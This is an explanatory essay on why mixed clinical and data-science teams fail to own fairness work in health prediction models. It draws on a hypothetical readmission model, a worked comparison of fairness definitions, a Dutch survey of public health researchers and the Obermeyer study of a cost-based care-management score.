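# Why Interdisciplinary Teams Struggle to Assign Responsibility for Fairness in Applied Machine Learning

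## Who works on a health prediction model, and where fairness is decided

A health prediction model is a program that uses a patient's records to estimate how likely that patient is to fall ill, return to hospital or need extra care. Building and using one takes a mixed team of clinicians, who treat the patients; epidemiologists, who study how disease is distributed across a population; data scientists, who build the model; and managers, who pay for it. Suppose such a team agrees, while planning a model, that it should not disadvantage patients of one sex, income or ethnic background. The data scientist expects the clinicians to define "fair", while the clinicians think fairness is a technical property that the data scientist will check. The epidemiologist only has time to work on the data, and the manager assumes that someone is dealing with fairness. The model then goes into use without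 anyone having compared how well it works for different groups of patients.

They all share a concern for algorithmic fairness, the principle that a model should not produce or sustain systematic disadvantage for some groups of people, but they do not always act on it. Altamirano, Portegies and Ghebreab (2026) describe the same gap between concern and action in *From Awareness to Action*, where public health researchers in the Netherlands rarely carry out formal fairness assessments of their models.

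### Eight decisions in the life of one model

A hypothetical hospital wants to send nurses to patients who are likely to get worse after they go home. It has too few nurses to visit everyone, so a model will choose the patients. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (Chen, Pierson and colleagues, 2020) divides the life of such a model into five stages, from problem selection to what happens after deployment. This section divides it slightly further, into eight decisions, and names the profession that usually makes each one, though hospitals split the work in different ways.

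Managers and senior clinicians choose the problem the model should address. This hospital wants fewer readmissions. That aim already leaves out people who were never admitted because the hospital was too far away or too expensive, so they will never get a visit.

A data scientist then chooses the target variable, the quantity that the model learns to predict. No database records whether a patient got worse at home, so the data scientist settles on a close substitute, readmission within 30 days. Patients who got worse but stayed at home or went to another hospital then count as having done well. If that happens more often in one group, the model learns that the group needs fewer visits. *What is Fair?* (Gao, Chou and colleagues, 2024), a review of fairness definitions for health, calls this label bias and gives the example of an American care-management score that predicted cost instead of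 illness. Researchers write less about this decision than about the data. According to *Large Language Models for Mental Health Prediction*, a review of 201 papers, 53% raised questions of bias or clinical usefulness about data collection and only 22% about the definition of the outcome.

Data engineers and epidemiologists then assemble the records. Patients with low incomes have more missing measurements, partly because they have less access to care, so the model has less information to use when scoring them. A ward doctor could tell the team which diagnoses colleagues record carelessly, but published advice on building these tools rarely recommends involving one at this stage. *Healthcare practitioner involvement in data-driven clinical decision support development and evaluation* (Evans, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 32 frameworks that give such advice. Nine did not mention involving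 clinicians, most of the others treated clinicians as end users, and none suggested that clinicians help prepare the data.

The data scientist trains the model and decides which variables go in. Even if ethnicity is left out, other variables can carry the same information; researchers have shown that models can infer race from medical images. Leaving it out can also do harm. Gao and colleagues cite work on colorectal cancer in which a model that included race performed better, because family history, an important predictor, was less reliably recorded for Black participants. *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* (Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which including race did harm. An American calculator that estimated the chance of a successful vaginal birth after a caesarean gave African American and Hispanic women lower odds, and reliance on it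 steered non-White women towards further surgery. Its developers removed race in 2021.

Nobody can settle such a question from the data alone, and the people who could help are often not on the project. *Challenges and Facilitation Approaches for the Participatory Design* cites a review in which clinicians took part in about 30% of projects, mostly to write specifications or evaluate the finished system and less often to select variables. In *Machine and Deep Learning for the Diagnosis, Prognosis, and Treatment*, a review of cervical cancer models, 41% of the studies did not mention any medical specialist, though some of them may have involved one without reporting it.

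The data scientist usually runs the tests as well. A single accuracy figure can hide large differences between groups. If a minority makes up a tenth of the patients, a model that is right for 94% of the majority and 54% of the minority is still right 90% of the time. Only subgroup evaluation, which measures performance separately for each group of patients, would show the difference, and it is uncommon. Gao and colleagues cite a systematic review of models that identify diseases from electronic records, in which 5% of the studies assessed fairness.

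The model gives every patient a score, and the manager and the head nurse set the threshold that triggers a visit based on how many visits the staff can make. A lower threshold finds more of the patients who need a visit, but it also sends nurses to more people who don't. If the model scores one group too low, members of that group have to be sicker than other patients to get a visit under the same threshold.

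Nurses then start to use the model. *Engaging Hospital Staff to Identify Levers for Adoption of Clinical Decision Support* cites earlier research in which hospital staff ignored or overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. If alerts about one group are false more often, nurses have a reason to discount that group's alerts, including the correct ones. Relying too much on a model can also cause harm. Gao and colleagues give the example of a model that reads mammograms and catches a smaller share of cancers in women aged 40 to 49. A clinician who relies on it will miss a larger share of cancers in that age group.

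The last stage is monitoring, which means repeatedly checking a model once it is in use. Patients, treatments and equipment change, so a model that treated two groups alike in its first year may not do so in its fourth. Responsibility is least clear at this stage, because the developer, the organisation that built the model, may never see what happened to the patients, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it, may not employ anyone who can run the checks. Only three of the 32 frameworks that Evans and colleagues examined gave any advice on monitoring, and none of those three gave clinicians a role in it.

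### Three definitions and one set of patients

Fairness work consists of defining fairness, testing for disparities, correcting them, documenting and monitoring. The definition comes first, and teams have more than two dozen to choose from. Much of the argument is about three of them.

Demographic parity requires the model to flag the same share of patients in each group. Equal error rates, which data scientists also call equalized odds, require the model to miss the same share of patients who need care in each group and to wrongly flag the same share of those who do not. Equal predictive value requires the same share of flagged patients in each group to need care. Let D = 1 mean that the model flags a patient, Y = 1 mean that the patient needs care, and G be the patient's group. Demographic parity then requires P(D = 1 | G) to be the same for every group, equal error rates require P(D =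 1 | Y, G) to be the same for every group at each value of Y, and equal predictive value requires P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G) to be the same for every group.

In this example, the hospital has two groups of 100 patients. In group A, 40 patients need a visit, and in group B, 20 do. In both groups, the model correctly flags 75% of the patients who need a visit and wrongly flags 20% of those who don't.

| | Group A | Group B |
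|---|---|---|
| Patients who need a visit | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Flagged rightly | 30 | 15 |
| Flagged wrongly | 12 | 16 |
| All flagged | 42 | 31 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 71% | 48% |
| Share of unflagged patients who need a visit | 17% (10 of 58) | 7% (5 of 69) |

The two groups have equal error rates by construction. Demographic parity fails, with 42 alerts in one group and 31 in the other. Equal predictive value also fails, because a patient with an alert probably needs a visit in group A but is about as likely as not to need one in group B. A patient without an alert is more than twice as likely to need a visit in group A as in group B.

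Better programming would remove the conflict only if it eliminated false alarms. If p is the share of a group that needs care, s is the share of those patients that the model finds, and f is the share of the others that it wrongly flags, then the predictive value of an alert is ps / (ps + (1 − p)f). When s and f are the same in both groups and f is above zero, the predictive value differs whenever p differs. Gao and colleagues state more generally that, outside very restrictive conditions, no two of these three kinds of criterion can hold together when the outcome is more common in one group. A team can accept small gaps on several measures at once, but someone then has to decide how large those gaps can be.

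Different team members might well object to different numbers here. The following is an illustration, not a finding, although Altamirano and colleagues observed that data scientists tended to interpret fairness in technical terms and public health researchers in ethical and practical ones.

A clinician who makes the visits would object that only 48% of the alerts in group B are right, so more than half of the trips there are wasted, and each one takes a nurse away from somebody else. The clinician asks for a stricter threshold in group B. Suppose that this cuts the alerts there to 14, of which 10 are right. Alerts are now right 71% of the time in both groups. But the model finds only 10 of the 20 patients in group B who need a visit, five fewer than before. The data scientist objects to that 50% because the model still finds 75% of the patients in group A who need one.

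The epidemiologist questions whether the 40 and the 20 measure true need or only recorded need. If members of group B see a doctor less often, some of their illness was never recorded. Suppose ten more of them needed a visit and the model flags two of those ten, the same 20% as among everyone without a recorded need. Group B would then have 30 patients in need, of whom the model flags 17, or 57%. The error rates would not be equal, but a test against the hospital's own records would still show 75%.

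All three have a point, and the arithmetic does not show which concern should take priority. A similar dispute arises when a clinic double-books patients whom a model predicts will miss their appointments. The terms for fairness tests are also easy to confuse. Chakradeo and colleagues define "predictive rate parity" as requiring both alerts and non-alerts to be equally reliable across groups, whereas "predictive parity" in Gao and colleagues concerns only alerts. Two team members could therefore think they had agreed on a test and then run different ones.

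In *Fairness as an afterthought*, Banja, Gichoya and colleagues (2023) review eight notions of fairness, conclude that none fits every use, and recommend that developers and clinicians work out a definition together for each case. This seems right but incomplete, because a negotiation also needs someone with the authority to convene it and to end it if the parties keep disagreeing. Banja and colleagues concede that recruiting a diverse team leaves open how its members would settle a dispute.

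### Responsible, accountable, and the problem of many hands

The person responsible for a task has the job of carrying it out, while the person accountable for it answers for whether it gets done and has the authority to decide on it. In the hypothetical hospital, a data scientist could be responsible for the subgroup evaluation while the medical director is accountable for it. The director decides whether a result of 48% is acceptable and explains the decision if a patient's family asks. A task has an owner when someone in a named role is expected to see it through and has the power to do so. A data scientist who is told to test for disparities but cannot delay the launch does not own the task. People outside this field use these terms more loosely; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that responsibility overlaps with accountability, liability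 and blame.

The political scientist Mark Bovens treats accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, meaning a person or body that can demand an explanation, pass judgment and perhaps impose a penalty. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) draw four questions from this: who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances. The team from the opening paragraph could not say who was accountable. It would also have had trouble saying to whom, since a patient who got no visit has no way of knowing that a model was involved.

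Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this difficulty the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the argument to computing in 1996. Several groups of engineers write a program inside an organisation where no one makes all the decisions, and the result depends on other people's software and hardware. The person closest to the harm is often not the person who made the decision behind it. Cooper and colleagues, Nissenbaum among them, find that machine learning has made this worse, because teams go back and forth between the stages and many start from a component that another company trained for general use. In the hospital, clinicians wrote the records, a data scientist used them to build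 a score, a manager set a threshold on the score, and a nurse followed that threshold and skipped a visit.

Thompson's *Designing Responsibility* (2017) argues that individuals remain responsible for an outcome if they helped to cause it and acted neither in ignorance nor under compulsion. Ignorance is no excuse if a competent person would have expected mistakes of that kind. "Someone else would have done it" is no excuse either, because everyone involved could say the same. On this view, the data scientist who took readmission as the target without asking what it left out is partly responsible. But Thompson also grants that the damage an organisation does can exceed the sum of individual faults, so dividing up the blame afterwards will never fully account for it.

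His remedy is to assign people in advance to watch for defects in how the organisation works and to correct them or recommend changes. These people must be independent enough to resist pressure, but they must also know the organisation well. The two requirements conflict because inside knowledge tends to come from friendly colleagues. He admits that the remedy involves even more people, though with better-defined duties.

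Responsibility for fairness in a health prediction model can break down in three ways. Ownership may be unclear, because no one has been given the role or the person who has it lacks the power to stop anything. Incentives may be weak. Banja and colleagues point to developers whose employers put the return on investment ahead of fairness. Training may also be limited, since most data scientists come from engineering courses that taught little about fairness, while a clinician may never have heard the term "equalized odds". Each problem needs a different remedy. Naming an owner is easy and would be enough if unclear ownership were the only problem, but it would do little for an owner who has neither the time nor the knowledge to do the job.

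## A survey of public health researchers in the Netherlands

Altamirano and colleagues asked researchers who use machine learning in Dutch public health how much they knew about fairness and what they did about it in their projects. The Netherlands has universal health care, but ethnic minorities and people with low incomes still have more chronic illness and more trouble getting care. A model trained on the country's detailed electronic records could repeat those differences.

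The researchers first invited 33 experts to an interview. Four took part, two by video call and two in writing. Their answers helped shape an online questionnaire, which was open from February to August 2025. The team sent it to 105 people and also advertised it on social media and at academic events. Valid responses came from 73 people, meaning they completed at least 90% of the questionnaire and had an institutional email address the team could verify.

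The respondents came from much the same professions as the mixed team in the previous section. Data scientists made up 32%, public health researchers 29%, epidemiologists and biostatisticians 21%, and people in health policy or management 11%. Universities employed 41% of the respondents, hospitals 27% and government bodies 22%. But they answered as individuals, so the results cannot show whether a data scientist and an epidemiologist on the same project would describe it the same way.

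Nobody has a complete list of researchers in this field, so the team could not draw a random sample or calculate a response rate. People who already care about fairness were probably more willing to answer a 15-minute survey about it. Altamirano and colleagues therefore treat their percentages as describing the 73 respondents, not as estimates for the whole country.

### Training, definitions and practice

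Just over half of the respondents (51%) said their group or organisation had no training programme on algorithmic fairness, and another 8% said it planned to start one. Two people had regular training and nine had occasional workshops. When asked how they kept up with the subject, 47% named journal articles and 37% said they did not keep up. Nobody named internal training, not even the eleven people whose organisations offered it. Only seven respondents (10%) knew of a guideline or policy on fairness in their organisation.

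The shortage of AI expertise in public health predates this survey and extends beyond the Netherlands. In *AI's gonna have an impact on everything in society*, Morgenstern, Rosella and colleagues (2021) interviewed 15 experts in 2018 and 2019, all but one of them in North America. Many said that public health had too few people who understood AI and too little leadership on it, and thought cross-training would help.

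The Dutch respondents also had to define algorithmic fairness in their own words. Of these definitions, 29% were about treating everyone the same, 27% about avoiding discrimination on attributes such as race or gender, and 19% about equally good results across groups. Only 7% were about reducing inequities. Some respondents may have been echoing the questionnaire's introduction, which described fair decisions as ones that "do not favor certain groups over others". The definitions are also too general to settle a dispute like the one in the hospital example. A data scientist who wants equal error rates and a clinician who wants equally reliable alerts could both say they want equal treatment.

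Each respondent then picked one project and rated it on a five-point scale from "not at all" to "fully". The table groups the 73 respondents by their ratings; one person did not rate the definition of fairness.

| | Not at all or minimal | Moderate | Strong or full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity of the stakeholders involved | 26 | 33 | 14 |
| Diversity of the data | 27 | 29 | 17 |
| Definition of fairness | 42 | 25 | 5 |
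| Evaluation and mitigation of bias | 53 | 6 | 14 |
| Monitoring of fairness | 59 | 6 | 8 |

In 42 of the 73 projects (58%), the team had defined fairness minimally or not at all. The projects did better on stakeholder diversity, which was at least moderate in 47 of them, but diversity did not guarantee more than a minimal definition. Because the two groups add up to 89, at least 16 projects must have had both diverse stakeholders and a minimal or missing definition.

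Most groups looked for bias in some way. Two thirds (67%) said they ran sensitivity analyses of underrepresented groups, repeating an analysis to see whether the result held for them, and 52% discussed bias informally. Far fewer used formal fairness metrics (14%), such as the three compared in the previous section, or asked outside experts for a review (11%). They had reason to do more, since 44% of respondents had seen models predict less accurately for some demographic groups than for others.

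Mitigation was less common than looking for bias. In 53 of the 73 projects (73%), the team did little or nothing to evaluate and mitigate bias. The question combined the two tasks, so it is unclear how a team that tested carefully but corrected nothing would have answered. Monitoring was rarer still, with 81% reporting little or none. Altamirano and colleagues write that 11% did moderate or stronger monitoring, but that figure covers only the two highest ratings. The counts in their table come to 19%.

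The survey answers are self-reported, but published papers offer a partial check. Altamirano, Vreeken and Ghebreab (2025), in *Machine Learning and Public Health*, reviewed 35 studies from 2021 to early 2025 that trained a public health model and had Dutch data or authors. Of these, 31 (89%) never mentioned fairness. None used a fairness metric or reported errors separately for different groups. This is hard to reconcile with the 67% of survey respondents who reported analyses of underrepresented groups. Some teams may have run such analyses without publishing them, and some respondents may have been thinking of a routine statistical check. Respondents also seem to have overstated how often they report bias. Only 4% said that their group never reported it, whereas 31% of the reviewed papers did not discuss the risk of bias. The comparison is rough because the survey respondents did not necessarily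 write those papers.

The lack of monitoring may also have a simpler explanation, since only two of the 35 models in the review were in use. A model that never leaves the research group affects no patients, so there is nothing to monitor. The questionnaire had no question about whether the respondent's model had gone into use.

### Differences between professions and institutions

Altamirano and colleagues describe several differences between groups of respondents but give no counts. Data scientists were more likely than others to say their project had an explicit definition of fairness. Strong understanding was especially rare among epidemiologists and biostatisticians. Respondents in hospitals reported the most diverse stakeholders, and those in universities the least. Structured training was rare outside hospitals. Respondents in government paid the least attention to defining fairness.

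If these differences are real, the people best able to define fairness often work apart from the people who know the patients, and the epidemiologists who prepare the data may not recognise a fairness problem in it. But only 20 respondents worked in hospitals and 16 in government, and the finding that respondents aware of internal guidelines mostly worked in hospitals is based on seven people. Altamirano and colleagues did no significance tests because the numbers were too low. Experience could also explain part of the pattern, since early-career researchers mostly worked at universities and more experienced ones were more often in hospitals and government.

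### Willingness to give up accuracy

At the end of the questionnaire, respondents read about an invented health app that gave fewer lifestyle recommendations to people in poorer neighbourhoods. Altamirano and colleagues asked whether they would make the app's recommendations less accurate to give all income groups equal access. Of the 72 people who answered, 62% would have accepted a small loss of accuracy, 22% a moderate loss and 6% a significant loss. The 84% reported in the paper's text combines the small and moderate losses. In total, 65 people, or 90%, would have given up some accuracy.

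Of the 73 respondents, 65 were willing to give up accuracy and 53 had done little or no bias mitigation in their own work, so at least 45 must belong to both groups.

This gap may exist partly because agreeing to a trade-off in a hypothetical case has no consequences, and respondents could guess which answer sounded better. In a real project, lower accuracy might mean a missed diagnosis or a rejected paper. Other respondents may have been sincere but lacked the skills, data or authority to act. The gap makes it less likely that most of these researchers object on principle to trading accuracy for fairness, but it does not show which obstacle stopped them.

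Respondents were cautious about correcting the bias even in the invented case. When asked how they would report it in a scientific paper, all of them said they would do more than acknowledge it, but 38% would only suggest further research and 34% would propose future improvements. A further 15% would suggest corrections, and 11% would make them immediately. Altamirano and colleagues add the last two figures and write that 26% "implemented corrective actions", although the app did not exist and only eight people chose to correct it immediately. The wording of the question may explain some of the caution, because an author can recommend a change to an app without being able to make it.

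Respondents also ranked five possible remedies for the app. Their top priority was that recommendations should not be worse for any income group, with an average rank of 2.12. Regular updates to improve fairness over time came last, at 4.08, even though ranking them higher would have taken respondents no effort.

### Three theories and the Fairness-to-Action framework

To explain why awareness so rarely led to action, Altamirano and colleagues turned to three theories about why people fail to use what they know.

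They take the Knowledge–Practice Gap from medicine, where effective treatments often fail to reach patients. *Knowledge translation of research findings* (Grimshaw, Eccles and colleagues, 2012) cites a study in which American patients received only 55% of the care that guidelines recommended. The paper divides the problem into five questions: what knowledge should be passed on, to whom, by whom, how, and with what effect. It argues that better access to knowledge is unlikely to be enough, because individual clinicians can't control many of the barriers, such as financial disincentives or a lack of equipment.

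Grimshaw and colleagues report that, across 81 randomised trials, educational meetings improved care by a median of 6 percentage points, and by less when the behaviour was complex. Fairness work is complex, so courses alone would probably not close the wide gap in the Dutch survey. They also cite research in which health professionals often overestimated their own performance by 20% to 30%, which is another reason to suspect that the survey's self-ratings are too high.

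*Lost in Knowledge Translation* (Graham, Logan and colleagues, 2006) presents the Knowledge-to-Action Cycle as a funnel surrounded by a ring. The funnel represents the creation of knowledge, in which researchers combine single studies into reviews and turn the reviews into tools such as guidelines. The ring represents the seven steps of putting that knowledge to use. People identify a problem and select the relevant knowledge, adapt it to local conditions, look for barriers, carry out a change, monitor whether colleagues use the knowledge, evaluate the results, and keep the change going. A hospital might start from a guideline on subgroup evaluation, adapt it to its readmission model, and then find that its records lack data on income.

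Graham and colleagues allow different people to take on different steps, so researchers can produce knowledge and leave its uptake to others. The cycle therefore sets out the tasks without assigning them to anyone. *Using the Knowledge to Action Framework in practice* (Field, Booth and colleagues, 2014) found 146 papers that referred to using the cycle, but only ten had built the whole project around it. Those ten reported keeping the change going less often than any other step.

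The Knowing–Doing Gap is a management theory from a 2000 book by Jeffrey Pfeffer and Robert Sutton, who studied companies that knew how to improve but did not do so. According to the summary in National Academies' *The Knowing Doing Gap*, they identified five obstacles. People treat talking about a problem as solving it, repeat old habits without thinking, fear punishment if something new goes wrong, neglect whatever the company does not measure, and compete with colleagues instead of learning from them.

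Altamirano and colleagues combined these theories into the Fairness-to-Action framework, which has three parts. The What questions, based on the Knowledge–Practice Gap, cover what people know about fairness, who knows it and where they learned it. The How questions, based on the Knowledge-to-Action Cycle, cover where that knowledge stalls before it becomes part of routine work. The Why questions, based on the Knowing–Doing Gap, cover the reasons within organisations. Two researchers matched the survey questions to each part and interpreted the answers accordingly. They concluded that knowledge about fairness is held more by individuals than by organisations, and that it stalls at implementation and monitoring because incentives favour accuracy and the professions work separately. They present the framework as a way to diagnose problems, not to prove their causes.

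### Whether the survey measured ownership and incentives

The survey gives the least support to the Why part, which matters most for assigning responsibility. None of the 26 questions was about who had to define fairness, who ran the tests, who could delay a model, or what managers, journals and funders rewarded. Altamirano and colleagues matched the five obstacles to questions about other topics.

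| Obstacle in the theory | Subject of the survey questions matched to it |
|---|---|
| Talk replaces action | How much the group reports bias; how far the project evaluated and mitigated it |
| Habit replaces thinking | How well the project defined fairness; how diverse its data were |
| Fear | What influences the decision to use machine learning; what makes using it difficult |
| Measurement replaces judgment | How far the project evaluated and mitigated bias; willingness to give up accuracy |
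| Internal competition | None listed |

When asked what made machine learning difficult to use, 41% of respondents chose legal or regulatory barriers, but this does not show that they were afraid. Some may have feared breaking a rule, while others may have waited a long time for permission to use data. The answer options did not include fear of blame or damage to a career. Altamirano and colleagues cite differences between professions and institutions as evidence of internal competition, but a hospital that offers more training than a university is not necessarily competing with it.

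They conclude that incentives "continue to favor accuracy and throughput", but the survey didn't ask what the respondents' employers rewarded. Answers to the one question about trading accuracy for fairness suggest the opposite, at least for the respondents' own preferences. The 2025 review offers some indirect support for the conclusion. In 23 of the 35 papers, the researchers described their sampling and missing data in moderate or extensive detail, which is normal in epidemiology, while almost none of the papers mentioned fairness. Researchers do seem to document what their field expects. Incentives could explain this, but so could training, because epidemiologists learn early on how to handle missing data.

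The evidence on ownership is just as indirect. The coders put none of the 73 definitions of fairness in the category they had set aside for context and accountability. But they could put each answer in only one category, and the question asked what fairness means, not who is in charge of it. A project with no definition and no monitoring may have had no owner, or an owner without time or training. The survey directly measured only one of the three problems from the previous section, limited training. Interviews by Morgenstern and colleagues offer some outside support for unclear ownership. One expert found it "hard to see that drive coming from within public health", but was talking about the adoption of AI in general, not about fairness.

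### What the researchers recommend

Altamirano and colleagues recommend three main changes. Teams should make their definition of fairness an explicit design requirement, organisations should build up their own training, and anyone who reports bias should link the report to a specific correction. They also want journals, conferences and funders to require subgroup evaluation and bias audits, and they want affected communities to help decide what counts as fair. The survey did not test any of these measures. Altamirano and colleagues call for further studies that observe what teams do and test whether ethics reviews, funding criteria or compulsory training would change it.

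Some of the advice follows directly from the answers. If a definition had been a condition for starting work, the 42 teams with little or no definition would have had to write one or explain why they had not. But someone would still have to enforce this. The recommendations address researchers, groups and institutions in general and call for "shared accountability", but they do not specify which team member approves the definition or decides what to do when a test shows a disparity. In a team where everyone already assumes that a colleague is dealing with fairness, sharing accountability more widely could make the problem worse.

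## A care-management score that predicted cost instead of illness

The American care-management score that Gao and colleagues gave as an example of label bias was in wide use, unlike most of the models in the Dutch review. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found that Black patients had to be sicker than White patients to get the same score. They did not name the product, but New York's regulators identified it as Impact Pro, which the insurer UnitedHealth Group sold through its subsidiary Optum. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply similar scores to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

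### How the score chose patients

A care-management programme gives patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals want to offer them to the patients who will benefit most. Benefit is hard to estimate for an individual, so hospitals assume patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. Need is also hard to measure, so the developer of the score used the next year's medical costs as a proxy.

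The model used a year of insurance claims to predict each patient's total medical costs for the following year. Its inputs included age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs, but not race. The hospital in the study ranked patients by this prediction and automatically put forward everyone above the 97th percentile for the programme. For patients above the 55th percentile, it sent their primary care doctors information from the records and asked them to consider enrolment.

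The developer had good reasons to choose cost. Sicker patients usually cost more, insurers record what they pay, and one aim of the programme was to save money. Predicting cost was also common practice in the industry. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used scores, including this one, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. But Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues point out that care management mainly prevents medical crises and increases spending on primary care and help at home. The developer could instead have predicted illness itself, or only the avoidable costs of emergency visits and hospital stays.

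### Equal accuracy on cost, unequal illness

The researchers obtained scores and health records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. All of them had insurance.

Black and White patients with similar scores had similar costs the following year. At the median score, costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. A data scientist who compared only costs would have found little wrong.

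When the researchers compared illness instead, Black patients at the 97th percentile had 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8, a difference of 26%. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score, so differences in how doctors recorded diagnoses probably don't explain the whole gap.

Both results can be true because the hospital's Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Earlier research suggests the reasons include poor transport, jobs that leave no time for appointments, discrimination by doctors, and patients' distrust of doctors. The study did not measure how much each one contributed.

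At a given score, Black and White patients had about the same average cost the next year, but not the same average number of active chronic conditions. In a simplified case, each condition adds k dollars to a patient's yearly costs, and Black patients cost d dollars less than White patients with the same number of conditions. At the same predicted cost, Black patients then have d/k more conditions on average. If k were $3,000 and d were $1,800, they would have 0.6 more. Predicting cost more accurately would not close this gap, because the costs themselves differ between equally sick patients.

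A demographic parity test would have been even more misleading. The score would have seemed to favour Black patients, who made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the automatic threshold. But they were sicker, with an average of 1.9 chronic conditions against 1.2 for White patients, and their share of places was still too low for their level of illness.

The researchers simulated a correction to estimate how much the score underrepresented Black patients above the threshold. They replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill. The share of Black patients above the threshold rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A real model might not raise the share as much, because it would have to predict illnesses that the simulation took as given.

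The researchers also trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the target variable. The table describes the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's scores.

| Target variable | Black patients in this group | Share of all patients' costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
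| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. The selected patients also accounted for less of the spending, which a buyer hoping to save money might not welcome.

After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated it on 3,695,943 insured patients nationwide. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a target that combined health with cost, leaving the rest of the model unchanged, and the excess fell by 84% to 7,758. This reduction refers to excess illness in the manufacturer's national data and is separate from the rise in the share of Black patients to 46.5%, which comes from the simulation at one hospital.

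### Who could have caught it

The researchers had no contact with the manufacturer until they had finished, so they documented what the score did but not what its developers had discussed.

Optum's data scientists knew that the target was cost. The model's inputs included diagnoses, and the company was able to compare chronic conditions by race once the researchers had raised the problem. It probably could have done so before selling the score, although it may not have had data on race during development. The score predicted cost well, so the company's usual tests gave it little reason to look. Government Technology reported that UnitedHealth defended the score by saying the model predicted cost as intended.

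The hospital in the study had all the data the test required, because the researchers used its own scores, diagnoses, laboratory results and records of race. It is unknown whether anyone there had the job of comparing them. Other buyers may have lacked some of this data, since insurers have claims but often no laboratory results, and many organisations lack data on race.

Some buyers may not have known what the score predicted. In his testimony to the US Senate, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, Obermeyer (2024) objected that many developers sell cost predictors as measures of health risk or health need. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021), a guide for health organisations, gives an example in which the head of a population health team can explain only that the software predicts "risk". The reader learns from the developer's promotional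 materials that it predicts costs.

Buyers also had little reason to investigate. Mark Sendak is a data scientist at Duke Health whose team took the study as a warning when it began work on a sepsis model. He told the podcast Tradeoffs that finding such bias takes a lot of time and money and that there are few incentives to look for it.

The doctors knew the patients best, but they barely changed the share of Black patients in the programme. Of the patients who joined, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, and the difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.83). Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score would have produced 26.9%. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but their own test only weakly supports this. Eligibility rules also affected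 enrolment, so the figures do not measure the doctors' judgment alone.

A likely explanation is that each doctor saw one patient at a time. A doctor might notice that a very sick patient was missing from the list, but an average difference of one condition between two groups would not show up in a single consultation. Even so, UnitedHealth pointed to doctors' expertise as a safeguard and described the score as only one piece of information, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. The enrolment figures suggest this safeguard had very little effect.

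### How another company arrived at its target

The study could not show how Optum's staff came to choose cost. In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) describe a comparable choice that they observed directly. One of them spent six months in 2017 as a data scientist at an American technology company and conducted more than 50 interviews there. Their main case is a subsidiary, which they call CarCorp, that collected the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan and sold those details to car dealers.

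The project manager wanted to improve the quality of these leads so that dealers would keep buying them. Some colleagues thought quality depended on a person's salary, and others thought it depended on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They eventually agreed that a good lead was a person whom a particular dealer would finance. The data scientists would therefore have to predict each dealer's financing decisions, but few dealers shared them with the company.

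The business analysts suggested using credit scores instead. CarCorp had these for about a tenth of its leads, and only as ranges that varied by supplier. Market research and word of mouth suggested that people with a score above 500 were much more likely to get a loan, so the team defined "quality" as a credit score above 500. This made the ranges easier to reconcile, because the team now had to predict only whether a score was above or below 500.

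The change affected who might get a loan. Nearly everyone had some chance of reaching a dealer under the first target, while people below 500 might never reach one under the second, even if dealers had financed similar people before. But the first target would also have reproduced the dealers' past preferences, including any prejudice, so Passi and Barocas do not call either target fairer. They note that the staff never explicitly debated the ethics of the choice and were trying to cope with missing data, awkward ranges and the price of better information.

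The model never went into use. Its predictions near the threshold were barely better than chance, and the project stopped after the team decided not to buy more data. This is one case from car finance, although the researchers saw similar negotiations in other projects at the company. The case makes it plausible that Optum's staff also saw cost as a practical solution, but it can't show that they did. It also shows why a single fairness review at the start of a project may fail. A reviewer who approved "lead quality" as the target in the first meeting would have had to review the target again when it became a dealer's decision, and once more when it became a credit score.

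### The playbook's remedy and what became of the score

Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues tell organisations to list all their algorithms, screen them for bias, retrain or suspend the biased ones, and set up a permanent structure to prevent new problems. To screen a model, the organisation first records the "actual target" that it predicts and the "ideal target" that it should predict. People have to define the ideal target because automated checks cannot supply it. The organisation then checks whether groups with the same score differ on the ideal target, as the 2019 study did with chronic conditions.

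In one of their examples, a hospital wanted to check how its emergency department decided which patients to see first. Emergency doctors and experienced nurses listed the dangerous conditions they would not want to miss. Physicians and data scientists then translated the list into diagnoses, tests and outcomes in the hospital's records. They found that the existing method caught these conditions more often in White patients than in Black patients. The clinicians defined the need and worked with data scientists to make it measurable. The hypothetical hospital at the start lacked this division of labour.

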